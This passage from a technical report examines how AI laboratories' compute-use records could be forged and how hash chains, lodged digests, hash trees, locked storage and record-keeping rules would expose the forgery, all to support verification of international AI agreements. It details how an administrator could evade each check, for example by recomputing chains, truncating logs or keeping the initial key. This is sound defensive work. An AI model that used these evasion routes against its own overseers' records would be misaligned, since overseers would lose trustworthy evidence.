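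The FDA can act on incomplete records without proving what a deleted test showed. Similarly, WADA had to prove only that the data was not authentic. This makes an inspector's job much easier, because a forger who destroys the original figure may also destroy the only proof of what it was.

### What known cases can show

None of these letters describes a company that successfully edited the audit trail itself. That may be because few companies try, or because inspectors do not notice when they do.

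All collections of known cases have this problem. Suppose there are 100 retroactive edits, 80 by hurried forgers and 20 by careful ones, and that examiners catch 75% of the hurried forgers but only 5% of the careful ones. (These figures are invented.)

| | Caught | Not caught |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried forgers | 60 | 20 |
| Careful forgers | 1 | 19 |

Careful forgers would make up 20% of all forgers but less than 2% of those in the 61 known cases. Someone who studied the known cases would find that nearly all the forgers were hurried and made mistakes, and might conclude that forgery is very difficult.

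Associated Press' *Doping report obtained by AP shows depths of Russia cover-up* (2019), which draws on a confidential 89-page WADA report, describes the Moscow forgers working around the clock to change the data before WADA's experts arrived. If they had finished in 2016 and used the servers normally for two years, new data would probably have overwritten many of the remnants. The forged messages might also have attracted less attention if the Russian side had not pointed them out to WADA.

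The examiners had unusual advantages too. WADA already suspected the laboratory, had an outside copy to compare with its data, and spent more than 6,000 hours investigating, about three years' work for one person. COPA had a strong reason to pay for a thorough examination. Most records never receive this much attention. Neale and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found 27 published techniques for recognising tampering, none with a public implementation that practitioners could use.

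The cases still show that remnants can survive on a real server after an administrator has tried to wipe it, and that a tribunal will accept those remnants as proof. Routine inspections like the FDA's come closer to giving a detection rate, because inspectors do not have to wait for an accusation or a leaked database. But even if inspectors chose sites at random, they could count only the forgeries they recognised.

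## Digests held outside the forger's control

WADA could identify the deleted Moscow messages because it had an older copy of the whole database. A laboratory can protect its records in a similar way without giving them to anyone, by sending an outside custodian a 32-byte digest of the records that reveals practically nothing about them.

### Hash functions

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one row or a whole database. The same input always gives the same digest.

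A toy digest of the number of GPU-hours is the remainder after dividing it by 997. The forger's edit from 12,000 to 1,200 changes this digest from 36 to 203, so someone who had written down 36 would notice the edit. But 1,033 also has a remainder of 36, so a forger who knew the rule could change 12,000 to 1,033, which is still far below the approval threshold, without changing the digest. With SHA-256, finding a second input that gives a particular digest would take about 2^256 attempts, which is more than any computer could make.

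### Hash chains

Storing a digest beside each record does little good, because the forger can replace both. A hash chain links the digests together:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)

Here H is the hash function, and h_i is the digest stored with record i. Each digest depends on its own record and the previous digest, and therefore on every earlier record. If someone changes record 48,213, its digest no longer matches, and correcting that digest makes the next one wrong.

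In a table of 60,000 rows, the forger would have to recompute 11,788 digests, which takes a computer well under a second. A chain therefore stops only people who can change the records but not the digests. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) acknowledge this limit in the audit log of their software, which screens plans for editing genomes. The same administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it, so they could rewrite the log from any point and recompute the later digests.

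Ali and colleagues also point out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. A forger can therefore truncate the log by deleting its newest entries, and it will just look shorter.

### Keys that change after every entry

One way to stop a forger from recomputing the digests is to make them depend on a secret key. The result is a tag that only someone with the key can produce. But if the key stays on the machine, an administrator can use it too. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solved this for one kind of forger by replacing the key after every entry:

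1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere begin with the same secret key, A_0.
2. For each entry, the logging machine extends the hash chain and computes a tag from the chain's newest digest and the current key.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one, A_(j+1) = H(A_j), and erases the old key.

An intruder who breaks in on 10 June finds only that day's key. They can't run the hash function backwards to get the keys from March, so they can't produce a valid tag for an altered March entry. The trusted machine still has A_0, so it can compute every later key and check every tag. This protection for entries written before a break-in is called forward integrity. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) credits Bellare and Yee with first defining it for audit logs.

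Ma and Tsudik found that Schneier and Kelsey's method did not prevent truncation, because the trusted machine had no record of how many entries the log should contain. An intruder could also fool anyone who checked only the final tag. The chain uses no key, so the intruder could alter recent entries, recompute the chain and tag its new end with the current key. Checking every tag would expose this. To fix both problems, Ma and Tsudik combined all the tags into one and erased the separate ones. An intruder who deleted entries would then have to remove those entries' contribution from the combined tag, which requires keys that no longer exist.

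Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues describe XLog, a current method of this kind, in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025). It keeps a combined tag in memory and occasionally saves an encrypted copy with the log. If somebody alters the log, an auditor can find the last saved tag that still matches and trust everything before it. Without encryption, an intruder could cut the log back to a saved tag and present that tag as the current one. Zhao and colleagues tried two known attacks 20 times each. XLog detected the tampering every time and correctly identified the unaltered entries.

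Forward integrity does not work against a laboratory that plans to forge its own records. All these methods assume that the machine is uncompromised at first and that an intruder takes control later, but the laboratory controls the machine from the first entry. It can keep a copy of A_0 if it generates A_0 itself, and if inspectors generate and install A_0, an administrator can copy it from the machine's memory. Anyone with A_0 can derive all the later keys and produce valid tags for a false history. Schneier and Kelsey accept that nothing can protect entries written after an attacker takes control, and in this case every entry is written after that point.

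The method is still useful against a single dishonest engineer who gains administrator rights in June. A tamper-resistant chip could also hold the key, but it would have to resist tampering by an owner with years of physical access to it.

### Lodging the digest

Suppose the laboratory instead sends the newest digest in its hash chain to an outside custodian every midnight. The job in row 48,213 ends on the afternoon of 14 March, so that night's digest covers it. On 10 June, the forger changes the row and recomputes the chain on every machine in the laboratory. On 1 July, inspectors recompute the chain from the laboratory's records, and the result does not match what the custodian received.

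This method needs no secret key, so it works even though the laboratory controlled its machines from the start. The custodian only has to receive the digest before the edit and keep it safe.

The lodged digests also help to locate the edit. *Forensic Analysis of Database Tampering* (Pavlou and Snodgrass, 2008) does this by rechecking earlier digests to find the last one that still matches. In the example, the digest from 13 March matches and the one from 14 March does not, so the altered record dates from 14 March. Finding out when it was altered requires an earlier inspection. If everything matched on 1 June, the edit happened between then and 1 July. Pavlou and Snodgrass found that the range becomes much wider if the forger also changes the record's timestamp.

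A digest is small enough to send in almost any way. Schneier and Kelsey suggested reading one, shortened to 20 decimal digits, over the telephone. They warned that this length gives moderate protection against a search for data that matches a particular digest, but not against a search for any two inputs with the same digest. The second search matters here because the laboratory writes the original records. It could prepare a true version and a false version with the same 20-digit digest after about ten billion attempts, which is easy for a modern computer. With the full 32-byte digest, it would need about 2^128 attempts.

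Schneier and Kelsey also proposed that machines record each other's newest digests in their own logs. A forger can still rewrite all the logs together if the laboratory owns every machine. Including a machine owned by another company makes that company an outside custodian.

### The exposure window

Lodged digests do not protect a record during its exposure window, which lasts from when the record is written until the next digest covering it is lodged. If a job ends at two in the afternoon and the laboratory lodges a digest at midnight, a forger has ten hours to change the record, and the midnight digest will match the false version. The forger can also truncate the log during this time, but the custodian can prevent truncation after that by keeping the number of entries with each digest.

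Lodging digests more often shortens the window and costs very little. Suppose the scheduler also writes an entry every minute with the number of chips each job is using. The job in row 48,213 used 500 chips for 24 hours, and the last column of the table shows how much of its use a forger could still change when it ended:

| Time between digests | Digests in two years | Total size | GPU-hours still open to change |
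|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 104 | 3.3 KB | Up to 12,000 |
| A day | 730 | 23 KB | Up to 12,000 |
| An hour | 17,520 | 561 KB | Up to 500 |
| A minute | 1,051,200 | 34 MB | About 8 |

With hourly digests, the entries for at least 11,500 GPU-hours are already fixed when the job ends. To hide the job, a forger would have to start falsifying entries while it was running, which requires planning and is no longer retroactive editing.

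The custodian needs to know when each digest is due. Otherwise, the laboratory could stop submitting digests for a few hours, edit the records and then submit one, and nobody would notice the longer gap.

### Trees of hashes

To check one record in a chain, inspectors have to work forward from it to the next lodged digest, and to compare two distant digests, they have to go through every entry between them. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, describe a log of 80 million events in which the proof for one randomly chosen event would require an average of 40 million hashes. They replaced the chain with a tree, in which each digest above the records combines the two below it. The single digest at the top, called the root, depends on every record.

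A tree with four rows is small enough to work out by hand. The digest of each row is again the remainder after dividing its GPU-hours by 997:

| Row | GPU-hours | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| 48,211 | 300 | 300 |
| 48,212 | 2,500 | 506 |
| 48,213 | 12,000 | 36 |
| 48,214 | 700 | 700 |

To combine two digests, multiply the left one by 31 and the right one by 17, add the results, and again keep the remainder after dividing by 997:

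- Left pair: 31 × 300 + 17 × 506 = 17,902, which gives 953.
- Right pair: 31 × 36 + 17 × 700 = 13,016, which gives 55.
- Root: 31 × 953 + 17 × 55 = 30,478, which gives 568.

The laboratory deposits 568 with the custodian. If the forger later changes 12,000 to 1,200, the row's digest becomes 203, the right pair's becomes 247 and the root becomes 841.

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. For row 48,213, the laboratory hands over the row and two digests, 700 and 953. The inspectors compute 36 from the row, combine it with 700 to get 55, and combine 953 with 55 to get 568. This matches the lodged root, and they needed no other row.

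The proof needs one digest for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of records adds only one level. For 1,048,576 records, the proof needs 20 digests, or 640 bytes. A chain would need about 524,000 digests on average, or 17 MB.

A consistency proof shows that the laboratory has only added records since an earlier root. Suppose it had also lodged a root after the third row, when the tree contained only the left pair and row 48,213. The calculation for that root is 31 × 953 + 17 × 36 = 30,155, which reduces to 245. To prove that the later root extends this one, the laboratory sends the digests 953, 36 and 700. The custodian combines the first two to get 245, then uses all three to get 568. Both roots therefore cover the same first three rows, which the custodian has not seen.

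Sending the custodian digests instead of a full database log partly solves the confidentiality problem. However, a job record has few plausible values, so somebody could work out a row by hashing each one until the result matched the row's digest. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this.

Crosby and Wallach also showed how to prove that a list of search results is complete. Each point in the tree stores a summary of the records below it, such as the largest value, and the digests cover these summaries too. In the example, the left pair would store 2,500 and the right pair 12,000. Inspectors who asked for every job above 7,000 GPU-hours could skip the left pair and know they had missed nothing. The laboratory would reveal its large jobs and a few maximum values but not the rest of its work. Someone still has to check the summaries, because the laboratory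 could have stored a false maximum.

### Showing different versions to different people

A laboratory could keep two hash trees, one with 12,000 in row 48,213 and one with 1,200, and give the root of each to a different custodian. Both trees would be internally consistent, and each custodian would find that the new roots it received followed correctly from the old ones.

Crosby and Wallach suggest that recipients compare their roots, or that the laboratory publish every root publicly. Once one person has roots from both trees, the laboratory can't produce a consistency proof between them. A single custodian who keeps every root would also prevent the laboratory from showing different trees to different people, as long as inspectors compare the records only with the custodian's roots.

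Crosby and Wallach stress that a log's operator who knows nobody will ever check a particular root can change the records it covers. *Verifiable data structures*, transparency.dev's introduction to software for such logs, says auditors also need a history of old roots, because otherwise the operator could rebuild the whole tree around a false record. The custodian could request a consistency proof with every new root, since each proof takes less than a kilobyte for a log of this size.

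### Speed

In 2009, Crosby and Wallach reported that their tree could add 1,750 events a second on one core of an ordinary desktop processor. Digital signatures took up 83% of the processing time, and Crosby and Wallach estimated that moving this work to other processors would raise the rate to 10,500 events a second. The department servers that supplied their test data produced only about ten. The tree took up 13.6 GB on top of the log's 14 GB, roughly doubling the space needed.

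Even that prototype could have added all 60,000 rows of the job table in 34 seconds. Speed matters more for detailed system logs, which can record every file that a program opens. Zhao and colleagues built XLog into Nitro, a logging system that runs inside the Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system. Each processor core tags its own entries, so the cores don't have to wait for one another. Nitro's processing overhead was 10 to 25 times lower than that of earlier systems in demanding tests on a 36-core machine, and 2 to 10 times lower in more typical work. These ratios can't be compared with the 2009 figures, because XLog uses secret keys and has no tree.

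Heavily loaded systems can also lose entries before writing them. In the demanding tests, QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system, lost between 31% and 98% of its log data, while Nitro lost at most 2.2%. A lost entry leaves no tag, so even a 2.2% loss could be an innocent explanation for many missing events.

### Databases that produce their own digests

A job table is harder to protect than a log because, if the digests covered only the current rows, every honest correction would look like forgery. Snodgrass, Yao and Collberg (2004), in *Tamper Detection in Audit Logs*, avoided this by modifying MySQL to keep every version of a row, with hidden columns recording when each version began and ended.

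An ordinary update would then leave both 12,000 and 1,200 in the table's history. To remove the 12,000, a forger would have to change the stored history directly, and the history would no longer match the digests. This distinguishes an open correction from a hidden one much more clearly than leftover data can.

In the simplest version of the design, the database sends a digest of every changed row to an outside notarisation service, which returns a receipt. Snodgrass and colleagues rejected this version as too slow and expensive, since one transaction can change millions of rows and the service charges for each digest. They combined the changes in each transaction into one digest, hashing each row while it was still in memory, and linked the transactions in a chain so that the database needed to contact the service only periodically. Pavlou and Snodgrass report that, with the full set of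 improvements, notarisation slowed a busy database by only a few percent.

A forger might rerun every transaction on a fresh copy of the database, with 1,200 in place of 12,000. The new database would be internally consistent, but its digests would not match those the service had received in March. The forger could have the new digests notarised, but they would carry June dates.

Commercial ledger databases now offer similar protection. Microsoft includes it in SQL Server 2022 and in Azure SQL Database, its cloud service. The engine keeps old versions of rows, combines the changes in a tree of hashes and links the results in a chain. Azure can automatically send a digest to separate storage about every 30 seconds. If the laboratory's administrators can change that storage too, the digests may protect the records no better than an ordinary hash chain.

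Inspectors may need to check a digest years after the laboratory lodged it, so the custodian should also keep an exact description of how to compute it. Otherwise, unaltered records could fail the check because a product has been discontinued or the software formats dates slightly differently. Amazon, for example, ended support for its ledger database, QLDB, in July 2025.

### What a digest cannot show

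A matching digest shows only that a record has not changed since the laboratory lodged the digest. If the scheduler wrote a false figure of 1,200 in the first place, the digest will still match. In the slides for their 2009 talk, Crosby and Wallach list the inability to keep "junk" out of a log as a limitation of their method.

Digests also do not show that the laboratory recorded everything. It could run a job on chips that the scheduler does not manage, or keep a separate set of records for the custodian. Every proof would still succeed because the missing job was never in the tree. As with a rigged scheduler, inspectors would need evidence from outside the records, such as the number of chips delivered.

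A digest that doesn't match proves that the data changed but not why, since a disk fault could cause the same mismatch. The custodian also can't recover the figure of 12,000 from a digest, so the laboratory could delete the original records and claim to have lost them. Schneier and Kelsey note that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it takes something physical, such as a paper printout or a write-once disc.

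## Write-once storage and retention rules

Write-once storage blocks changes and deletions until a set retention period ends, so it preserves the original figure of 12,000 GPU-hours, which a digest cannot do. If the scheduler copies the record of every finished job there, inspectors can still read the original row after the forger changes the one in the database.

In *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told stockbrokers how to store their records. It noted that a "finger print" of a record reveals an alteration but does not preserve the original.

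Digests are still useful alongside write-once storage. If the laboratory replaced the whole write-once copy with a false one, a digest deposited in March would expose the swap. Using both would take very little storage, since the job table is only a few megabytes.

### What vendors mean by "immutable"

Vendors describe several kinds of storage as immutable, and some of them offer an informed forger little resistance:

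| Storage | What prevents a change | Who could still get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical write-once media, such as a recordable optical disc | Writing marks the disc permanently | The owner, by destroying or replacing the disc |
| A software lock that an administrator can lift | The software checks the user's permissions | Anyone with the right permission |
| A software lock that no account can lift before the period ends | The software refuses every request to change or delete the data | Someone who controls the software or the disks beneath it |

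Amazon's S3 storage service offers both kinds of software lock. In governance mode, users with a particular permission can delete a locked object or change its lock. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* adds that Amazon's web console sends the override request by default, so these users can delete a locked object as they would any other. In compliance mode, nobody can delete the object early, shorten its retention period or switch it to governance mode, not even the root user, who otherwise has full control of the customer's account.

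Neither mode stops the forger from uploading a false version on 10 June or hiding the record behind a deletion marker. The locked version from 14 March would still contain 12,000, but inspectors would have to ask for the full list of versions to find it.

The lock also has to last until the inspection. If S3 locked the record for 90 days on 14 March, the laboratory could delete it from 12 June, 19 days before inspectors arrived on 1 July. Administrators can set a default period for a bucket, S3's name for a container of objects, but a period attached to an individual upload overrides it. Inspectors should therefore check each record's expiry date or that the bucket has a rule setting a minimum period.

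S3 has two kinds of hold for keeping a record when nobody knows the inspection date. A legal hold has no expiry date, but any user with the right permission can remove it, so it would not stop an informed forger. An event hold is stronger in compliance mode because the retention period starts only when somebody releases it. With a one-year period, a forger who released the hold on 10 June would still have to wait until the following June to delete the record.

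The storage manufacturer NetApp sells a similar lock, called SnapLock, for appliances that customers can run on their own premises. NetApp's *Learn about ONTAP SnapLock* describes an Enterprise mode, in which a compliance administrator can delete a locked file early through a procedure that the appliance records in an audit log. An administrator can also destroy whole storage volumes before their files expire, except for the volume that holds the audit log. An early deletion should therefore leave a record that the same administrator can't immediately remove.

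SnapLock's Compliance mode prevents users from deleting files early, and the appliance blocks attempts to reinitialise the disks. After a file's retention period ends, users can delete it but still cannot modify it. SnapLock can also protect a growing file, such as a log, while letting programs add data to the end.

A forger might try to make a lock expire early by moving the clock forward. SnapLock prevents this with a separate clock that an administrator can set only once. According to NetApp's *SnapLock feature in ONTAP 9*, the clock then counts hardware ticks, and no administrator can advance it. Inspectors would still need to know that the clock was set correctly, since the laboratory could set up a second appliance with a false date and present it as the original.

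Optical discs have a similar weakness, because a forger who can't alter a disc may be able to burn another one. The SEC requires firms to give each optical disc a serial number, but the number would expose a replacement only if someone other than the forger knew which one to expect.

### Who could still defeat a lock

Even if no account can lift a lock, somebody owns the disks, maintains the software and pays for the service.

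| Who | What they could do | Evidence inspectors might find |
|---|---|---|
| The holder of the Amazon account | Close the account, which Amazon gives as the only way to delete an object in compliance mode early | A missing account, and Amazon's records of its closure |
| The owner of an appliance | Destroy the disks, or edit them outside the appliance | Missing or damaged disks; after a careful edit, perhaps only a mismatch with an outside digest |
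| The vendor | Change the software that enforces the lock | The vendor's own records of the change, if it shares them |
| The holder of the encryption keys | Destroy the keys | Locked data that nobody can read |

Closing the account or destroying the keys would remove the 12,000 but could not replace it with 1,200. It would also destroy or disable many other records, which inspectors would notice. It could still be worthwhile for a laboratory with a lot to hide, especially if the laboratory could blame an accident. NetApp warns that it can't guarantee access to locked files on encrypted drives if a customer loses the key or if too many failed unlock attempts permanently disable a drive.

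The owner of an appliance is more dangerous because they might be able to change the figure. SnapLock stores data on ordinary rewritable disks, and its rules apply only while NetApp's software controls the disks. The full-control argument therefore still holds if the laboratory keeps the appliance in its own building. Editing the disks convincingly would be harder than changing a database row, but a state-backed team might manage it.

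When a laboratory stores its records with Amazon, Amazon holds the disks, so a forger would need help from someone there. AWS's description of compliance mode covers customers' accounts but not what Amazon's own engineers could do. Amazon would be a reasonable outside custodian for most laboratories. But several large AI developers belong to companies that run their own clouds, and storing the records in the parent company's cloud would put the forger and the vendor under the same management.

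Combining products can also weaken a lock. In Enterprise mode, SnapLock can move rarely used data to a cloud service to save space. NetApp warns that SnapLock no longer protects the moved data, because a cloud administrator can delete it.

### SEC Rule 17a-4

SEC Rule 17a-4 sets retention periods for broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Its current text, the eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires them to keep their main trading records and ledgers for at least six years and most business communications for at least three.

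The SEC first allowed electronic storage in 1997, provided firms used a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. In 2003, it accepted rewritable disks if they had built-in hardware and software controls that prevented changes and that nobody could turn off. It rejected systems that relied on passwords or approval policies, which only reduce the risk of changes. Amazon's governance mode would not meet this standard.

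In 2019, the SEC accepted software-only locks. NetApp's documentation is out of date because it still describes the rule as requiring an integrated hardware and software system.

A larger change came with the SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), which lets firms keep an audit trail instead of using write-once storage. For each record, the trail must include:

- every modification and deletion
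- the date and time of each action that created, changed or deleted the record
- the identity of the person responsible, if there was one
- whatever else is needed to protect the record's authenticity and recreate the original

The SEC made the change mainly because firms were running write-once systems only to comply with the rule. The write-once copies were static and awkward to use, unlike the firms' everyday systems, which were constantly updated and easy to search. One firm, LPL Financial, called its write-once system expensive to build and maintain. Even SEC staff usually asked for records from the everyday systems.

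Some firms wanted a looser rule that required only "appropriate systems and controls", as the US commodity futures regulator does. The SEC refused because examiners can't test such a standard as easily as an audit-trail requirement, which they can check by asking a firm to produce the original version of a changed record.

The SEC designed the audit trail to protect records as well as write-once storage does, which seems too optimistic if the forger is an administrator. A successful test shows that the system can recover changes made through the system itself, but the forger might bypass the audit trail by editing offline, and might also be able to alter the trail. The SEC acknowledges that its staff would ask for the write-once copy if they suspected an alteration, but a firm that has switched entirely to audit trails may no longer have one.

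The audit trail also doesn't cover changes made before a record becomes final. The SEC originally proposed requiring firms to be able to recreate interim versions, but it dropped this after firms asked what the rule covered. A broker's list of trades may change all day, but the requirement applies only to the finished daily record. If an AI laboratory followed the same rule, its scheduler could update a job's GPU-hours many times without keeping the earlier totals. A forger could then change the figure just before the record became final.

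Like lodged digests, both options depend on the firm to enter true and complete records. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* reports that, from 2022, the SEC and the industry's own regulator imposed more than $1.1 billion in penalties on firms that failed to preserve business messages sent outside approved channels. Write-once storage could not have preserved those messages because they never reached it.

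The rule also used to require every firm with electronic records to give an outside party access to them, so that the SEC could get copies if the firm refused to provide them. Since the 2022 amendment, a senior executive can take on this duty instead. That may be adequate when a firm is slow to cooperate, but it offers little protection if senior management is responsible for forging records.

A separate provision requires companies that hold records for a broker, including cloud providers, to promise the SEC access. *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers*, from the securities industry trade group SIFMA, proposes abolishing this requirement. SIFMA argues that the SEC has rarely if ever used such a promise to get a firm's documents, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*. Rare use is a weak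 reason to abolish the requirement, because the possibility of outside access may discourage a firm from hiding records.

### 21 CFR Part 11

Drug makers in the US must follow a different rule, 21 CFR Part 11, for electronic records they keep for the FDA. The rule has been in force since 1997 and does not require write-once storage. Its controls for closed systems, where the people responsible for the records also control who can use the system, include limiting access to authorised people and being able to detect invalid or altered records.

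Part 11 requires the computer to keep a secure, time-stamped audit trail of actions that create, change or delete records. A new value must not obscure the old one, so if an analyst changes a result from 12 to 8, an inspector should still be able to see the 12. The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record and make it available to the FDA.

The rule works well for catching an analyst who changes an inconvenient result, provided someone else administers the system. It relies on the company as a whole wanting accurate records, or at least on its administrators not helping to falsify them. It doesn't require an outside party to hold a copy or a digest, so an AI laboratory could comply and still have an administrator who could alter both row 48,213 and the audit trail.

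Many companies do not meet even this standard. In *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, published by an industry society, Buta calls the audit-trail clause one of the industry's most under-implemented requirements for computer systems. The disabled audit trails and shared accounts in the FDA's warning letters are consistent with that assessment.

### Laws that require deletion

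A lock that nobody can lift may also prevent a company from deleting data when the law requires it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and in some circumstances gives people the right to have it erased. NetApp lists the GDPR among the regulations that SnapLock can help customers meet. But if a customer locked someone's personal data for ten years by mistake, Compliance mode would prevent the customer from erasing it.

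In 2003, the SEC considered it prudent for a system to keep a record permanently if nobody had specified a retention period. This protects investors from missing records, but it is a poor default for personal data.

The conflict is smaller when EU or member state law requires the organisation to keep the data, because the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for such duties. An American rule would not qualify by itself, and neither would a laboratory's voluntary promise to inspectors. The exception could cover records kept under an international agreement if the EU or its member states wrote the record-keeping duty into law, but only for the data that the duty required.

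Much of the remaining conflict is avoidable because inspectors rarely need personal data to check how much computing a job used. The laboratory could list the engineer as user 317 in row 48,213 and keep the matching name in a separate list that it can edit. The SEC accepts a unique identifier in place of a name in a broker's audit trail. If the laboratory later had to delete the engineer's name, the locked record would still show 12,000 GPU-hours, but inspectors would have more trouble finding out who ran the job. The user number might still count as personal data if other records could connect it to the engineer.

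Locking a whole database or its write-ahead log is riskier, because either may contain customers' names and messages as well as job records. One solution is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy that key when the data must be erased. Regulators may not always accept this as erasure. This method also lets whoever holds the keys make locked records unreadable, so the laboratory should not be able to destroy any key needed to read the GPU-hour records.

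## Storage settings an agreement could require

A laboratory that plans to forge its records will not volunteer to lock them or deposit digests of them, so an international agreement would have to require these steps. Published proposals for such agreements would require reliable records but contain little detail on how a laboratory should store them.

### What the proposals ask for

Scher lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research. One is the rule on auditable records, which would cover meeting notes and code changes as well as compute workloads. Scher thinks this would be easier to introduce than stationing auditors inside a laboratory but would give weaker evidence. Scher ranks it tenth of the twelve mechanisms for declared organisations. Inspectors could compare the records with things they can check themselves, such as product releases.

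A variant is a cryptographically signed ledger of the organisation's code, kept for later audit. A signature shows that the key holder approved the ledger, so if the organisation holds the key, it can rewrite the ledger and sign the new version. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), on audit evidence for AI systems, similarly argues that signatures mean little in practice without established identities and public records that others can monitor.

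*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that AI systems used in AI or chip development keep logs of their activities, which a trusted verifier could read. Data centres would also keep a registry of how they used their chips, with everything needed to repeat a training run. The verifier could then rerun parts of a job in a data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the registry would take less than a year to develop and the activity logs one to five years.

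*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification: security features in AI chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. It discusses storage mainly as a privacy problem, because verifiers may need training data or users' prompts. One suggestion is to keep this data only briefly, perhaps for days. That period makes sense for medical questions typed into a chatbot but would be far too short for job records, since the job in row 48,213 had been over for 88 days when the forger changed its figure.

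*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement between the US and China under which each would declare large training runs in advance. Laboratories and cloud providers would have to generate tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed secretariat would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories. But "tamper-evident" could mean digests stored in another country or just a hash chain on the laboratory's own server, where an administrator could recompute it in under a second.

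### Eight possible settings

The settings below are inferred from the evidence on forgery and detection, not taken from any of these proposals. They are meant to expose edits, since no setting can prevent a laboratory from changing data on its own machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) recommends the same standard for hardware that verifies AI treaties. The burdens are rough estimates for a laboratory with 60,000 job records and a database that writes 40 GB of log a day.

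| Setting | Trace preserved | Who must hold it | Burden | What still defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly digests of every record system | Proof that a record has changed since that hour | At least two outside custodians | Under 1 MB per system in two years | A record that was false from the start; an edit within the hour |
| Locked copies of finished job records | The original figure | An outside custodian | A few megabytes; some loss of secrecy | A false original; a custodian who helps the forger |
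| Notice before rebuilds and migrations, with a locked copy of the old files | The reason for the change, and any remnants in the old files | Inspectors hold the notice; the laboratory holds the copy | Delays to engineering work | An edit made before the copy |
| Logged administrator actions | Logins, commands, shutdowns and changes to logging | An outside custodian, who receives each entry at once | Little storage; intrusive for staff | Offline editing; software that leaves out some actions |
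| Baseline image | The records and software as they stood when the agreement began | An outside custodian holds a sealed copy or its digest | One full copy | Edits made before the image |
| Archived transaction logs for two years | Changes made through the database, often with the old values | The laboratory; a custodian holds each file's digest | About 29 TB | Deletion of the archive; a decoy database |
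| Locked nightly snapshots for two years | The files as they stood each night | An independent storage provider, or the laboratory if a custodian holds the digests | Possibly tens of terabytes | An edit before the next snapshot; destruction of the disks |
| Larger file system journals | The times of changes to files | The laboratory, unless it sends out copies | About 190 GB for two years on a busy server | An informed forger |

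The laboratory can store the bulky files itself as long as another party holds their digests. A forger could then destroy an archived log file but not alter it unnoticed, so the agreement should treat missing files as a violation in themselves, much as the FDA can act on incomplete records. The snapshots must have a lock that no account can lift early.

The baseline image is a complete copy of the record systems, taken on the day the agreement takes effect. Inspectors can replay the archived transaction log from it. Without it, a laboratory could rewrite its history just before submitting the first digest, and every later check would confirm the false version.

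Inspectors also need to know that the laboratory did not prepare the digests long in advance. In their 2019 paper *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten solved this problem for nuclear declarations by adding a random number from the inspectors to the data before hashing it, so the inspected state could not have computed the digest before receiving the number. If inspectors give the laboratory a new number every day, the laboratory must have computed each digest after that day's number arrived and before the custodian received the digest.

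### Row 48,213 under these settings

Suppose the agreement takes effect on 1 January, before the job ends on 14 March. When inspectors arrive on 1 July, three weeks after the edit, each setting would tell them something different:

| Setting | What inspectors find on 1 July |
|---|---|
| Lodged digests | Row 48,213 does not match the digest from 14 March |
| Outside copy | The original row, with 12,000 GPU-hours |
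| Notice of rebuilds | No notice of any work on the database in June |
| Administrator actions | A login and an update on 10 June or, after an offline edit, a shutdown |
| Baseline image | Nothing about the job, which is more recent, but a copy of the scheduler software from before it ran |
| Archived transaction log | The update itself or, after an offline edit, no entry that accounts for 1,200 |
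| Snapshots | 12,000 at midnight before the edit and 1,200 the following midnight |
| File system journal | A change on 10 June to the scheduler's log for March |

The digests and the outside copy are enough to prove that the figure changed and to recover the original. The other settings help show when and how it changed, which matters if the laboratory says an engineer corrected a typing error. If an engineer had corrected the figure openly, the next hourly digest would have covered both the old figure and the new one.

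A forger who knew about the settings would probably not wait until June to alter the records, because hourly digests cover most of the chip-use entries while a job is still running, and later edits would not match them. The forger could still enter false records, but would have to do so before knowing which jobs inspectors will ask about.

Daley warns that discovering a prohibited run after somebody has trained and copied the model is informative but comes too late to serve as a warning. By 1 July, the model from this job would be 109 days old. If the agreement let a program at the secretariat read each outside copy on arrival, the program could have flagged the job on 14 March, because the job's 12,000 GPU-hours are well above the approval threshold of about 7,000.

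### Mailbox declarations

Nuclear inspectors already use a similar method. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, trace it to a 1984 proposal for a uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth in the US. By 2006, some nuclear fuel factories had been using it for two decades. It has four steps:

1. Every day, the operator enters the plant's receipts, production and shipments in a "mailbox", such as a tamper-resistant computer, for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).
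2. The operator keeps each cylinder of uranium on site for an agreed residence time.
3. Inspectors arrive at random times with little notice and open the mailbox.
4. They weigh and test a sample of the cylinders and compare the results with that day's declarations.

When entering a false weight, an operator does not know whether inspectors will come while the cylinder is still there. Boyer and colleagues also proposed video surveillance of the points where cylinders connect to the plant, to catch anyone removing an undeclared cylinder after an inspection is announced but before the inspectors arrive.

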